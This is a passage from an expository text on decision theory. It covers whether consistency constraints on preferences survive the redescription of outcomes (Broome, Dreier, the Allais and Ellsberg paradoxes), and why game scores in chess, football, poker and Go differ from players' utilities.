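| Indifference to future Tuesdays | Unsupported by reasons | Pain doesn't distress him on Tuesdays |
| Altruism within a mile | Unsupported by reasons, and perhaps morally bad | He has to limit his giving somehow |
| Counting grass | None, if he enjoys it and understands why he does it | |
| Wanting a saucer of mud | Unsupported by reasons | He can say what appeals to him about it |
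| Turning on radios | Unsupported by reasons | Silence makes him miserable |
| Coherent Caligula | Morally bad | |
| Future-bias | Unsupported by reasons, or inconsistent over time | Time is a neutral ground for preference |
| Sour grapes | Ill-informed, if the fox misjudges the taste | He knows they are sweet and has stopped caring |

None of these people has inconsistent preferences at any one time. The Tuesday man's and Victoria's preferences do conflict from one day to the next, but the consistency conditions behind the theorems don't determine whether rationality forbids this.

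Moderate Humeans accept the first two complaints. They can also make the moral complaint, as long as they don't call it a charge of irrationality. Someone who thinks Caligula's preferences are rational may still think that he is wicked and that we should do whatever it takes to stop him. Humeans and their critics disagree only about whether a preference can lack the support of reasons when the agent is consistent and knows the facts. The cases of the mud, the radios and Tuesday's agony are the best evidence that it can, because there is nothing else in them to object to.

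Caligula is the most disturbing of these characters, but he is weaker evidence because it is hard to be sure that we find him irrational and not just evil. Parfit deliberately leaves open whether rationality requires everyone to care about the needs of others. If it does, Caligula is failing to respond to a reason he has, and his cruelty is irrational as well as evil. If it doesn't, he may have no reason to stop, even though his victims' suffering gives us a reason to intervene.

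## Whether consistency still means anything if outcomes can be redescribed

On the moderate Humean view, people can rationally want anything, as long as their preferences are consistent. But whether preferences are consistent depends on which outcomes we count as the same. In 1993 Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who picks a slice of cake before somebody else does. She takes the medium slice when there is a small, a medium and a large one, but the small slice when the large one is missing. She seems to prefer medium to small in the first case and small to medium in the second, so no ranking of the three slices fits both choices.

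The guest violates the *contraction property*, which requires that someone who would choose an option from a menu also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, treat this condition as more basic than transitivity, because someone who violates it isn't following any fixed ranking of the options.

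Yet the guest's choices make sense, because she likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. In Sen's other example, a woman would rather have tea at an acquaintance's home than not go. When he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she doesn't go, because she has learned something about him from the extra option. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are rational by their form alone, without knowing what the person is trying to do.

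Defenders of the standard theory usually reply that we have described the options badly. If we call the slices "largest", "second-largest" and "third-largest", the guest takes the second-largest both times. The woman is choosing between staying away and having tea with a man who keeps cocaine, which wasn't one of her options before.

### Maurice's cycle

John Broome's example of Maurice raises the same problem for transitivity. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay home. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured to him, not cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, although he has a sensible reason for each.

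We can remove the cycle by counting "home" as two outcomes. Maurice likes staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and dislikes it when the alternative was mountaineering. His ranking is then:

home (Rome was offered) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (mountaineering was offered).

This looks like a better description of what Maurice cares about. But Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows that redescribing outcomes can also make preferences transitive when someone has no good reason for them. Herb wants only a high return on his investments. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. His preferences become transitive if we distinguish "Fiat when Renault was offered" from "Fiat when Volkswagen was offered".

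### Why relabelling always works

We can do the same for any choices whatever. Label each option x with the menu M it comes from, and let

u(x, M) = 1 if the agent would choose x from M, and 0 if not.

On every menu, the options she would choose have a utility of 1 and all the others have 0. So whatever she chooses, she maximises u. For the guest, the numbers are:

| Menu | Small slice | Medium slice | Large slice |
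|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium | 1 | 0 | – |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This ranking is complete and transitive, like any ranking that a utility function represents. The contraction property can't fail either, because it compares choices of the same option from different menus, and now no option appears on more than one menu.

This version doesn't cover someone who chooses differently from the same menu on Monday and Tuesday, but we can extend it by labelling outcomes with whole histories. Let π be a rule that specifies what the agent does at each moment, given everything that has happened so far. For any complete history h, let u(h) = 1 if all her acts in h agree with π, and 0 otherwise. If she follows π, her utility is 1 however the world turns out, so her expected utility is also 1, the highest possible, whatever probabilities she assigns.

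Even the candidate who paid the dean $60 to get back the contract she started with maximises a function of this kind. It gives 1 to histories in which she makes exactly those trades. We can't use the money pump to show she has lost anything, because the argument depends on her preferring the contract and the $60 to the contract alone.

We can't write the function down until we know what the agent would choose, so it doesn't help us predict anything. It also implies that she is indifferent among all the things she would choose. The guest would have to value the medium slice from the full plate exactly as much as the small slice from the other one, and she may well not. The construction shows that some possible agent with consistent preferences would behave as she does, not that her own preferences are consistent.

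### Broome's dilemma

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this freedom to argue that the moderate Humean view is unstable. Mamou sets out the argument in steps, which we can put as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, but they are not transitive if home, Rome and mountaineering are the only outcomes.
3. They become transitive if we distinguish two ways of staying at home.
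4. If we may draw any such distinction we like, every pattern of preferences can be made transitive, and the requirement forbids nothing.
5. To prevent this, we must either refuse to distinguish certain outcomes or distinguish them and require people to be indifferent between them.
6. Both remedies imply that it would be irrational to prefer one of those outcomes to the other, and a Humean can't say this about any preference.
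7. So a moderate Humean must either accept that anything goes or stop being a Humean.

Broome calls a difference between two outcomes a *justifier* if it makes it rational to prefer one of them. His first remedy is to count outcomes as different only if there is a justifier between them. His second is to let us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but to require indifference between them unless there is a justifier. The two remedies have much the same effect. Maurice has a justifier if it really is cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. Herb has none, because the shares he turned down don't affect the return on the shares he bought.

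Moderate Humeans also accept a second constraint, which Broome traces to Hume. If you prefer the result of one action to the result of another, and don't care about the actions for their own sake, you should prefer the first action. But this constraint is just as easy to escape, because anyone who seems to violate it can say that he cares about one of the actions for its own sake.

It isn't always clear what counts as a justifier. Filipović imagines Maurice at home watching a documentary about mountains and feeling silly because he refused to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to distinguish the outcomes, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred isn't. If feeling silly isn't enough, Broome has to explain which feelings count. Anyone who applies Broome's principle faces this difficulty, but it doesn't help the Humean, who needs some limit that doesn't depend on which preferences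 are reasonable.

### Asking what the agent cares about

James Dreier proposed such a limit in 1996. On his view, we may distinguish two outcomes only if the agent cares about the difference. We can ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because of what turning down the mountains would mean. If he says he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational after all.

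Under Dreier's limit, transitivity still rules out some preferences. Maurice's four outcomes make six pairs, but he could only be offered three of them as choices. For example, nobody can offer him a choice between mountaineering and "home when Rome was the only alternative", because if mountaineering is available, Rome isn't the only alternative. Dreier thinks Maurice can still have a preference about this pair. He can imagine staying home when it wouldn't be cowardly, and ask himself whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. Since he prefers staying home in that case to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer it to mountaineering.

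Mamou objects that the test can give the wrong answer. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would rather ski than stay at home whatever the alternatives, so she fails the test we set Maurice, although her preferences make as much sense as his. Dreier could reply that in her case we should divide Rome, not home, into two outcomes. Her ranking from best to worst is then Rome (mountaineering was offered), mountaineering, home, Rome (home was offered), which is transitive. But we have to know what she cares about before we can choose the right test.

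Filipović objects that Dreier's test is too easy to pass. Herb might well prefer "Fiat when Renault was offered" to Volkswagen, and have all the other imaginary preferences that transitivity requires. Dreier would then have to call him rational.

A moderate Humean can accept that verdict. If Herb really cares which shares he turned down, he wants something besides a high return, and a Humean won't tell him he shouldn't. Dreier's limit also avoids Broome's dilemma, because it depends on what people care about, not on what they ought to care about. But transitivity then no longer rules out any pattern of choices. Broome had already concluded that even a moderate Humean must permit any pattern of *practical* preferences, meaning preferences between options that someone could actually choose between. Consistency still applies to the whole of what a person prefers, but we can never show that someone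 is inconsistent just by watching what she chooses. This is a serious problem for those who define preference as choice, but much less so for those who think preferences are judgements.

Philip Pettit's proposal is similar. He argues that we want outcomes because of their properties, and that we should distinguish outcomes when they differ in a property the agent desires or wants to avoid. In an example of Mamou's, John wants to go to the cinema, but going would disappoint his mother, so the same option has one property that attracts him and one that doesn't. Pettit concludes that decision theory can't stand alone, because it depends on our everyday understanding of people to determine what the outcomes are. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this differs much from Dreier's view, since we would usually find out what someone prefers by looking for the properties that move her.

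### Whether the theory needs a limit of its own

Mamou thinks Broome expects too much of decision theory. Before we apply the theory, we need a description of the decision that includes everything relevant to the agent, as Savage required. We can then use the theory to check whether her preferences are consistent under that description. Maurice can say that there are three outcomes or that there are four, but he can't say that both descriptions are complete. If there are three, he is irrational. Decision theory doesn't determine which description is right, and according to Mamou the moderate Humean view doesn't either, so Broome's argument doesn't undermine it.

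Mamou illustrates the division of labour with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 600 people unless we act. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to one that has a 1/3 chance of saving everyone and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. But when the experimenters describe the first programme as one under which 400 people will die, and the second as one with a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that 600 will, most people prefer the second. This is inconsistent only if "200 are saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome to the people choosing. Mamou wants a separate theory of representation to settle such questions.

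This is a fair account of how decision theorists work, but it leaves Broome's question for the theory of representation to answer. We still have to decide whether Herb is right to distinguish two ways of owning Fiat shares. If we go by what is relevant to Herb, we will allow the distinction. If we say that the difference shouldn't be relevant to him, we will be condemning a preference for its content. Mamou admits that a critic of Hume might still win the argument at this earlier stage.

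Filipović thinks every limit faces this choice. If the agent's own interests determine the outcomes, they also determine how she ranks them, so she will hardly ever be inconsistent. Any other limit needs a theory of which interests count. Filipović suggests we stop relabelling and accept that transitivity is required in some areas of life and not in others. Herb would then be irrational, because he is investing for profit, while Maurice might not be. These verdicts are attractive, but we would have to decide which choices belong to which area, and it is hard to see how to do that without deciding whether a fear of looking cowardly is a better reason than a dislike of Volkswagen's rivals.

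Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects the demand for limits on redescription altogether. He thinks much of the dispute is verbal. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they define utility over goods or sums of money, and their theory can be false. Philosophers mostly want to know how people should pursue their goals given their information, whatever those goals are. For that purpose, a utility function should cover everything the agent ultimately cares about, including politeness, fairness and regret. Any behaviour can then maximise expected utility, which Schwarz thinks is right, since someone's only goal might be to behave in exactly that way.

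Schwarz also argues that Broome's limit locates the irrationality in the wrong place. Suppose that rationality requires us to be indifferent between x and y, but a woman prefers x and would pay to get it. If the rules for describing outcomes force us to give x and y the same utility, she violates expected utility theory when she pays. Schwarz thinks she is doing what she should, given what she wants, and that if anything is irrational, it is her preference for x.

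This is a good reason not to build a theory of reasonable desires into the definition of utility. But it doesn't fully restore the moderate Humean view, because that view needs consistency to rule something out. On Schwarz's account, consistency still rules out the choice of a man who pours away the whisky he most wants to drink, but only realists about utility can say that his choice conflicts with his desires. Constructivists have no similar way to distinguish someone pursuing a strange goal from someone who is confused.

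### Wedgwood's objection from within

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, raises a separate difficulty for Humeans. He asks what they mean by a preference, rather than arguing that we ought to want certain things. He argues that, whatever they answer, either rational preferences needn't fit a utility function or utility is redundant.

If preferences are likings, even a rational person's preferences may not form a ranking, because likings can conflict. Wedgwood gives the example of reading Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* from cover to cover. The prospect might attract you because the book would be illuminating and repel you because it would be hundreds of pages of earnest argument. You would then like reading it more than not reading it in one way, and less in another.

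A preference might instead be a choice. Suppose someone is deciding between a career in the army and one in the church, thinks neither is better, and would be willing to choose either. Then a second army post becomes available, identical to the first except that it pays $500 more. She would now be willing to choose the better-paid post or the church, but not the original post. Wedgwood concludes that she now prefers the church to the original post, although she didn't before. No utility function can represent both facts, because the number it gives a career doesn't depend on the alternatives.

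Humeans might label each career with its menu. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every lottery we can make from the outcomes, and each outcome must stay the same from one lottery to another. If "the church, when these two army posts were available" can occur only on that menu, most of these lotteries are impossible. The 1s and 0s in the relabelling proof therefore show only that the agent's choices maximise *something*. We couldn't use lotteries to measure how much more she values one labelled outcome than another.

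Humeans have a better answer to the two-careers case. They can say that she prefers one option to another only if she would reject the second when those two are the only options. She then has no preference between the church and either army post, but prefers the better-paid post to the original. If she rejects an option only when she prefers another available one, she will choose as Wedgwood describes. Two utility functions can represent her preferences, one that puts the church above both posts and one that puts it below them.

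Finally, a preference might be a judgement about which option is better. Wedgwood argues that a rational person is often unsure how good her options are, so she should choose the one with the greatest *expected goodness*. Her preferences will then be consistent, but only because her beliefs about goodness are, and this explanation doesn't need utility. A Humean can reply, as before, that "better" means better by the agent's own standards. But the Humean must then explain what those standards are without treating them as likings or choices, and Wedgwood's first two arguments make that harder.

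### The Allais paradox

The best-known case for redescription involves risk. The French economist Maurice Allais presented it in 1952. In *The Allais paradox*, Mongin argues that Allais meant it as an objection about how a rational person should choose, not just as a prediction about how people do choose. We can state it using an urn with 100 numbered balls and prizes in millions of francs.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
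|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky 1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Safe 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Risky 2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought that a prudent person could reasonably choose Safe 1 over Risky 1 but Risky 2 over Safe 2. In the first choice you can be sure of a fortune, so it makes sense not to risk ending up with nothing. In the second you will probably get nothing anyway, so you may as well try for the larger prize. In experiments that Mongin reviews, between 27% and 61% of subjects violated expected utility theory in choices of this kind.

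To see the violation, write u for the utility of each prize. Someone who prefers Safe 1 must have

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) + 0.89 u(100).

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides gives 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). Someone who prefers Risky 2 must have

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100), which contradicts the first result. The two choices differ only in what balls 12–100 pay, and within each choice those balls pay the same whichever option you take. Under the independence condition, they should therefore not affect which option you prefer.

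The redescription appeals to regret. If you take Risky 1 and draw ball 11, you will regret having turned down a certain 100 million. If you take Risky 2 and draw ball 11, you will think that you were likely to get nothing anyway. So we should replace the 0 for Risky 1 with "nothing, with regret".

Suppose that getting nothing has a utility of 0, 100 million has 1 and 500 million has 1.2. Without regret, Risky 1 has an expected utility of 0.12 + 0.89 = 1.01, which beats Safe 1. But if "nothing, with regret" has a utility of −2, Risky 1 falls to 0.99, and Safe 1 is better. Risky 2 still beats Safe 2, by 0.12 to 0.11, so Allais's choices now maximise expected utility.

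### Three charges against redescription

Baccelli and Mongin make three complaints about this way of saving the theory. It is often incomplete, because it relabels only the outcomes that cause trouble. It is trivial, because it saves a condition by ensuring that it never applies. And it is insular, because it ignores what decision theorists have worked out about feelings such as regret. They propose to test each redescription by developing it into a proper theory.

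The regret explanation does badly on this test. Someone who takes Safe 1 and draws one of the first ten balls might regret missing 500 million, but the redescription leaves this out. Suppose we measure regret by how much more utility the other option would have given on the same ball, and choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. With the numbers above, Safe 1 has a greatest regret of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and Risky 1 has 1 − 0 = 1, so we choose Safe 1. But the greatest regrets for Safe 2 and Risky 2 are also 0.2 and 1, so we choose Safe 2 as well, instead of Risky 2 as in Allais's pattern. Any theory that compares the options ball by ball like this will ignore balls 12–100, as independence requires. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory can produce Allais's choices, but only by assuming a separate draw for each option, and it then violates independence.

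Disappointment works better, because it compares a result with what the same option would have paid if another ball had been drawn. In David Bell's theory, disappointment depends on how far the prize falls short of the option's average. Risky 1 pays 139 million on average and Risky 2 pays 50 million, so drawing ball 11 is much more disappointing with Risky 1. A sufficiently cautious person will choose Safe 1 and Risky 2. But her feelings about ball 11 then depend on what balls 12–100 pay, so her preferences violate independence. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that we can't both explain Allais's choices and keep independence.

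Schwarz would object that they are still treating sums of money as the outcomes. If disappointment is part of the outcome, Risky 1 and Risky 2 no longer give the same result on ball 11, so independence doesn't require the two choices to match. That is true, but it invites the charge of triviality again. We derived Allais's choices from expected utility, but we picked −2 because it gave the right answer. We can't easily check that number with lotteries either because, as Wedgwood noted, nobody can win "nothing, with regret at having refused a certain 100 million" without having refused it.

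We could test the redescription by offering the chooser a pill that would prevent her from feeling regret or disappointment about the draw. If she would then take Risky 1, the feeling was what she wanted to avoid, and the redescription was correct. If she would still take Safe 1, the redescription was wrong, and we would have to decide whether her preference for certainty is irrational or rationality does not require independence.

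Baccelli and Mongin are more sympathetic to the redescriptions of Sen's cases. In Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's theory, a social norm forbids certain options on each menu. The guest may take only the small or medium slice from the full plate, and only the small slice from the smaller plate, so she takes the largest slice she is allowed each time. This is a proper theory and it leaves nothing out, but Baccelli and Mongin object that the contraction property still holds trivially, since the medium slice is no longer permissible on the smaller plate.

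That charge seems too strong for the description we began with. If we label slices by their rank, "largest" and "second-largest" are on both menus, and the guest chooses "second-largest" from both. The contraction property applies to her choices, and she satisfies it. We can also predict that she will take the second-largest of four slices, and we would be wrong if she took the smallest. We can't make a testable prediction like this from the labels in our general proof, because we attach a new one to every menu.

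Baccelli and Mongin find the most promising redescription in a case by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each time, they prefer the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Yet the first preference suggests they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite.

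To redescribe this case, we number the balls and separate two uncertainties: which colours the balls are, and which ball we draw. Ball 1 is red, and balls 2 and 3 can be coloured in four ways. If every ball is equally likely to come up, the chances of winning are:

| Bet | Both black | 2 black, 3 yellow | 2 yellow, 3 black | Both yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
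| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose the four colourings are equally likely too. If we average each row, red ties with black, and the last two bets also tie. But suppose someone dislikes not knowing her chances, and we represent this by taking the square root of each chance before averaging. Red then scores 0.58 and black 0.49, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80. These scores match the preferences Ellsberg described, and they follow from a general rule we could apply to other urns.

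Baccelli and Mongin stress that we succeeded by redescribing the states and the bets while leaving the outcomes as plain sums of money. We also had to give up ordinary expected utility, since we no longer average the chances directly. They think there is no easy way to save the standard conditions, so we have to decide whether the conditions are correct or the people who violate them are reasonable.

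### Back at the ice cream counter

Rosa's preference for jalapeño bubble-gum over chocolate chip is rationally permissible whichever view of redescription is right. A single preference is consistent without redescribing any outcomes. Broome can also accept it, because the flavours taste different and Rosa enjoys one more than the other, which is a clear justifier.

The general claim that no preference between complete outcomes is irrational is harder to defend. Suppose Rosa also prefers chocolate chip to vanilla, and vanilla to jalapeño bubble-gum. We can call her preferences inconsistent only if jalapeño bubble-gum is the same outcome whether she turned down chocolate chip or vanilla to get it. If Broome is right, it is the same outcome unless something about the flavour she turned down gives her a reason to care. But then it would be irrational for her to prefer one case to the other without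 such a reason, and the general claim would be false.

On Dreier's view, the claim still holds, and we have to ask Rosa whether she cares which flavour she turned down. If she does, her preferences are consistent, however strange, but if she doesn't, she has made a mistake by her own standards.

Russell and Norvig's remark that a utility function can account for "any set of preferences" was false when we kept the outcomes fixed. If we may label each flavour with its menu, it becomes true of any choices Rosa could make. But then the existence of a utility function that fits her choices is no evidence that she is rational, because one would fit whatever she chose.

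## Why a game's score is not a player's utility

In tournament chess, a win scores 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. Organisers use these numbers to decide who finishes where in the tournament, not to measure how much a player wants each result. So although the rules list the possible results and give each one a number, they don't remove the difficulties we had with ice cream, where we had to decide which results count as the same and how much better one is than another.

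### What a draw is worth

If a player's utilities matched the score, a draw would be worth as much to her as an even chance of winning or losing, because 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. But Russell and Norvig point out that some players would be thrilled with a draw against the world champion. Suppose Anna, an amateur, assigns a utility of 1 to a win, 0.9 to a draw and 0 to a loss. The champion offers her a draw in a position where she would otherwise win with probability p and lose with probability 1 − p. Playing on has an expected utility of p, so she should accept unless her chance of winning is above 90%.

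Boris is playing in the last round of another tournament. He will take the only prize if he wins and get nothing otherwise. If the prize is all he cares about, a draw is as bad as a loss, and he gives both a utility of 0. He should turn down an offer of a draw even if his chance of winning is only 5%.

Many games would end in a draw anyway. Let w, d and l be the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss if the player continues, and let u be the utility of a draw. Playing on is better when w + d·u > u. Since 1 − d = w + l, this is the same as

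w / (w + l) > u.

A player should therefore compare the utility of a draw with the share of decisive games she would win. If she would win 20% of the time, draw 70% and lose 10%, her share is 2/3. Boris and anyone whose utilities matched the score would play on, but Anna would take the draw.

Anna cares about something the rules leave out, such as the story she can tell afterwards. Boris may care only about the tournament, but then the outcome that matters to him is the final table. The result of one game is a means to it, and in Savage's terms a small-world outcome. In the first round, before anyone knew the standings, he might have valued a draw at close to 1/2, and his tastes needn't have changed since then.

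Draws by agreement show that many players' utilities differ from the score. Suppose both players think that White would win a share p of the decisive games. If their utilities matched the score, White would gain from a draw only if p was below 1/2, and Black only if it was above 1/2, so they could never both gain. But if each values a draw at 0.6, both gain whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Players might also agree to a draw because each is too pessimistic about their own chances, but it would be surprising if this explained every case.

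### When only the order matters

For some purposes, it makes no difference whether Anna values a draw at 0.5 or 0.9. A chess program can choose its moves by *worst-case planning*, which means finding the worst result the opponent could force after each move and picking the move whose worst result is best. This only requires comparing results, not averaging them, so any numbers that put a win above a draw and a draw above a loss will lead to the same move.

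Russell and Song illustrate the difference with four numbers. One option leads to 0 or 40, and the other to 20 or 30. We can compare the options by their worst results or, if each option's two results are equally likely, by their averages. We then square all the numbers, which preserves their order.

| Method | First option | Second option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 20 | Second |
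| Worst case, squared | 0 | 400 | Second |
| Average | 20 | 25 | Second |
| Average, squared | 800 | 650 | First |

Squaring the score never changes a choice based on the worst case, but here it reverses the choice based on averages. A programmer can therefore use the official score in place of Anna's utilities when planning for the worst case, but not when averaging over chance outcomes.

Even worst-case planning fails for Boris, because his utilities don't preserve the order of the results: he values a draw the same as a loss. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, no opening move guarantees him a win, and every move has a worst-case utility of 0. To choose between them, he has to estimate the probability that his opponent will misplay the positions each one leads to.

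### Three points for a win

Football leagues used to give two points for a win and one for a draw. A team trying to maximize its average points would then value a draw the same as an even chance of winning or losing, as under chess scoring. FIFA adopted three points for a win in the mid-1990s. A gamble that wins with probability p and otherwise loses now averages 3p points instead of 2p, so it beats a draw when p is above 1/3.

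Suppose the score is level and a team can either attack, with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, or defend and be sure of a draw, which earns one point. When a win earned two points, attacking was worth 0.8 points on average, less than a draw. Now that a win earns three, attacking is worth 1.2. The manager should make a different decision, although the club still wants the same thing, perhaps to win the league or avoid relegation. The new rule changes which results help the club do that.

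The rule doesn't determine the club's utilities either. A club that needs one more point on the last day to avoid relegation may value a draw as highly as a win, whether a win brings two points or three.

It is harder to predict the effect on a whole match, because the rule also makes a lead more valuable:

| Event | Two points for a win | Three points for a win |
|---|---|---|
| A level team scores the winner | +1 | +2 |
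| A level team concedes the winner | −1 | −1 |
| A leading team concedes an equaliser | −1 | −2 |

A level team has more reason to attack than before, but a team that is one goal ahead has more reason to defend.

Moschini (2008), in *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting*, modeled these incentives with game theory and tested the model on 30 years of results from 35 countries. As the model predicted, the three-point rule led to a statistically significant rise in the expected number of goals and a fall in the share of drawn matches.

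Other studies have found less of an effect. Lee and Parinduri (2013), in *Does the Three-Point Rule Make Soccer More Exciting?*, looked for a sudden change in Germany's Bundesliga when the rule came in. They found no evidence of more goals or fewer draws, only some evidence that teams losing at half-time scored more in the second half. Stockholm University's *Three points for a win rule didn't make football more offensive* describes a study by Gebrenegus Ghilagaber and Parfait Munezero, who found significantly fewer draws but no general increase in attacking play. Teams scored enough to win and then defended, as we would expect if a lead had become more valuable.

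Moschini's data are by far the broadest, and a study of one league could easily miss a modest effect. There is better evidence for fewer draws than for more attacking football.

### What a poker chip is worth

Scores can also mislead us about prizes. In a poker tournament, every player starts with the same number of chips, and anyone who runs out is eliminated. The last player left takes first prize, the last one eliminated takes second, and so on. Unlike in a cash game, players can't exchange their chips for money along the way.

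Most serious players use the *independent chip model*, which Gilbert (2009) explains in *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion*, to estimate what a stack of chips is worth. If nobody gains or loses chips on average, a player's chance of finishing first equals her share of the chips. This is because a player with a share x who wins everything with probability f gains f(1 − x) − (1 − f)x on average, which is zero only when f = x. To find the chances of finishing second, we suppose that a particular player has won, remove his chips, and apply the same rule to the remaining players.

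Suppose three players hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the chips, and the prizes are 50, 30 and 20. The leader finishes first with probability 0.5. If the player with 30% wins, the leader holds 0.5/0.7 of the remaining chips, and if the player with 20% wins, she holds 0.5/0.8. Her chance of finishing second is therefore

0.3 × 0.5/0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.339.

That leaves a chance of about 0.161 of finishing third, and her expected prize is 0.5 × 50 + 0.339 × 30 + 0.161 × 20 ≈ 38.4. We can do the same for the others:

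| Share of chips | First | Second | Third | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.339 | 0.161 | 38.4 |
| 30% | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 32.8 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.514 | 28.9 |

The leader has two and a half times as many chips as the player in last place, but her expected prize is only a third larger. She would win only 50 with all the chips and would still get 20 with none.

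A bet that is fair in chips can therefore be a bad one. Suppose the two players with the most chips each stake 30% of all the chips on a coin toss. If the leader wins, she has 80% and her opponent is out. If she loses, she has 20% and he has 60%.

| Player | Before | If the leader wins | If the leader loses | Average after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 38.4 | 46.0 | 29.5 | 37.8 |
| Opponent | 32.8 | 20.0 | 41.0 | 30.5 |
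| Bystander | 28.9 | 34.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |

Both players who bet lose money on average, and the bystander gains it. Gilbert proves that, under the model, a fair bet against one opponent always lowers a player's expected prize and raises the expected prize of everyone who stays out, as long as the remaining prizes from second place down are not all equal. In this example, the leader needs a 54% chance of winning before she should accept the bet, and her opponent needs 61%. If the winner took all the prize money, a chip would always be worth the same amount, and the bet would not lower anyone's expected prize.

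The independent chip model is only an approximation. Diaconis and Ethier (2020), in *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM*, compare it with a simple game in which two players, chosen at random each round, bet one chip on a fair coin toss. Both models give the same chances of finishing first but different chances for the lower places. If two players have one chip each and a third has all the rest, the independent chip model greatly overestimates the chance that the third player will go out first. With N chips in all, it gives 2/(N(N − 1)), but the chance in the coin-tossing game shrinks in proportion to 1/N³.

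The effect on expected prizes can be much smaller. In Diaconis and Ethier's example, the 2019 World Series of Poker, Hossein Ensan had 63% of the chips when three players remained, competing for prizes of $10 million, $6 million and $4 million. His chance of finishing third is 5.1% in the coin-tossing game and 7.5% in the chip model. But his expected prize is about $8.44 million in the first and $8.39 million in the second, so in both cases his 63% of the chips was worth about 42% of the prize money.

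Kim (2025), in *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model*, tested the model on 2,500 records of players' chips at the end of a day's play. The model was clearly more accurate than assuming that players would finish in order of their chips. In the smaller fields, players in the top quarter by chips won more than the model predicted, by about 0.6% of the prize money, and those in the bottom quarter won less, by about 0.4%. An earlier test had also found this pattern, and Gilbert suggests it may arise because better players tend to have more chips, while the model assumes equal skill.

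These errors are too small to make chips proportional to prizes, and even the expected prize is not a utility. A player who badly wants to be champion may reasonably accept the leader's coin toss, because it leaves her chance of finishing first at exactly one half.

### Winning by half a point

A game of Go ends with a score for each player, and whoever has more points wins. A player might want only to win, or she might want to win by as much as possible.

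In May 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained that the program tries to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. If every win has a utility of 1 and every loss a utility of 0, expected utility equals the probability of winning.

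The two aims can require different moves:

| | If it wins | If it loses | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move | By 0.5 | By 0.5 | 90% | +0.4 |
| Bold move | By 30.5 | By 10.5 | 40% | +5.9 |

AlphaGo would play the safe move, but a program that maximised its average margin would play the bold one, because a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) gives this as a reason not to train Go programs on the margin.

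The conflict disappears if the program can work out the rest of the game and plan for the worst case. Any move that guarantees a positive margin guarantees a win, and its worst-case margin is better than that of any move that doesn't. A perfect player could therefore try to win by as much as possible without ever giving up a certain win. Real programs can't search to the end of the game from most positions, so they have to average over possible results.

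Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a program to maximise its margin on a 9 × 9 Go board. It played fifteen games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, and lost fourteen, though it was clearly ahead in several. In balanced positions, it often tried to increase its margin instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost by playing too aggressively. It was also weaker than comparable versions of SAI, a program trained on wins and losses.

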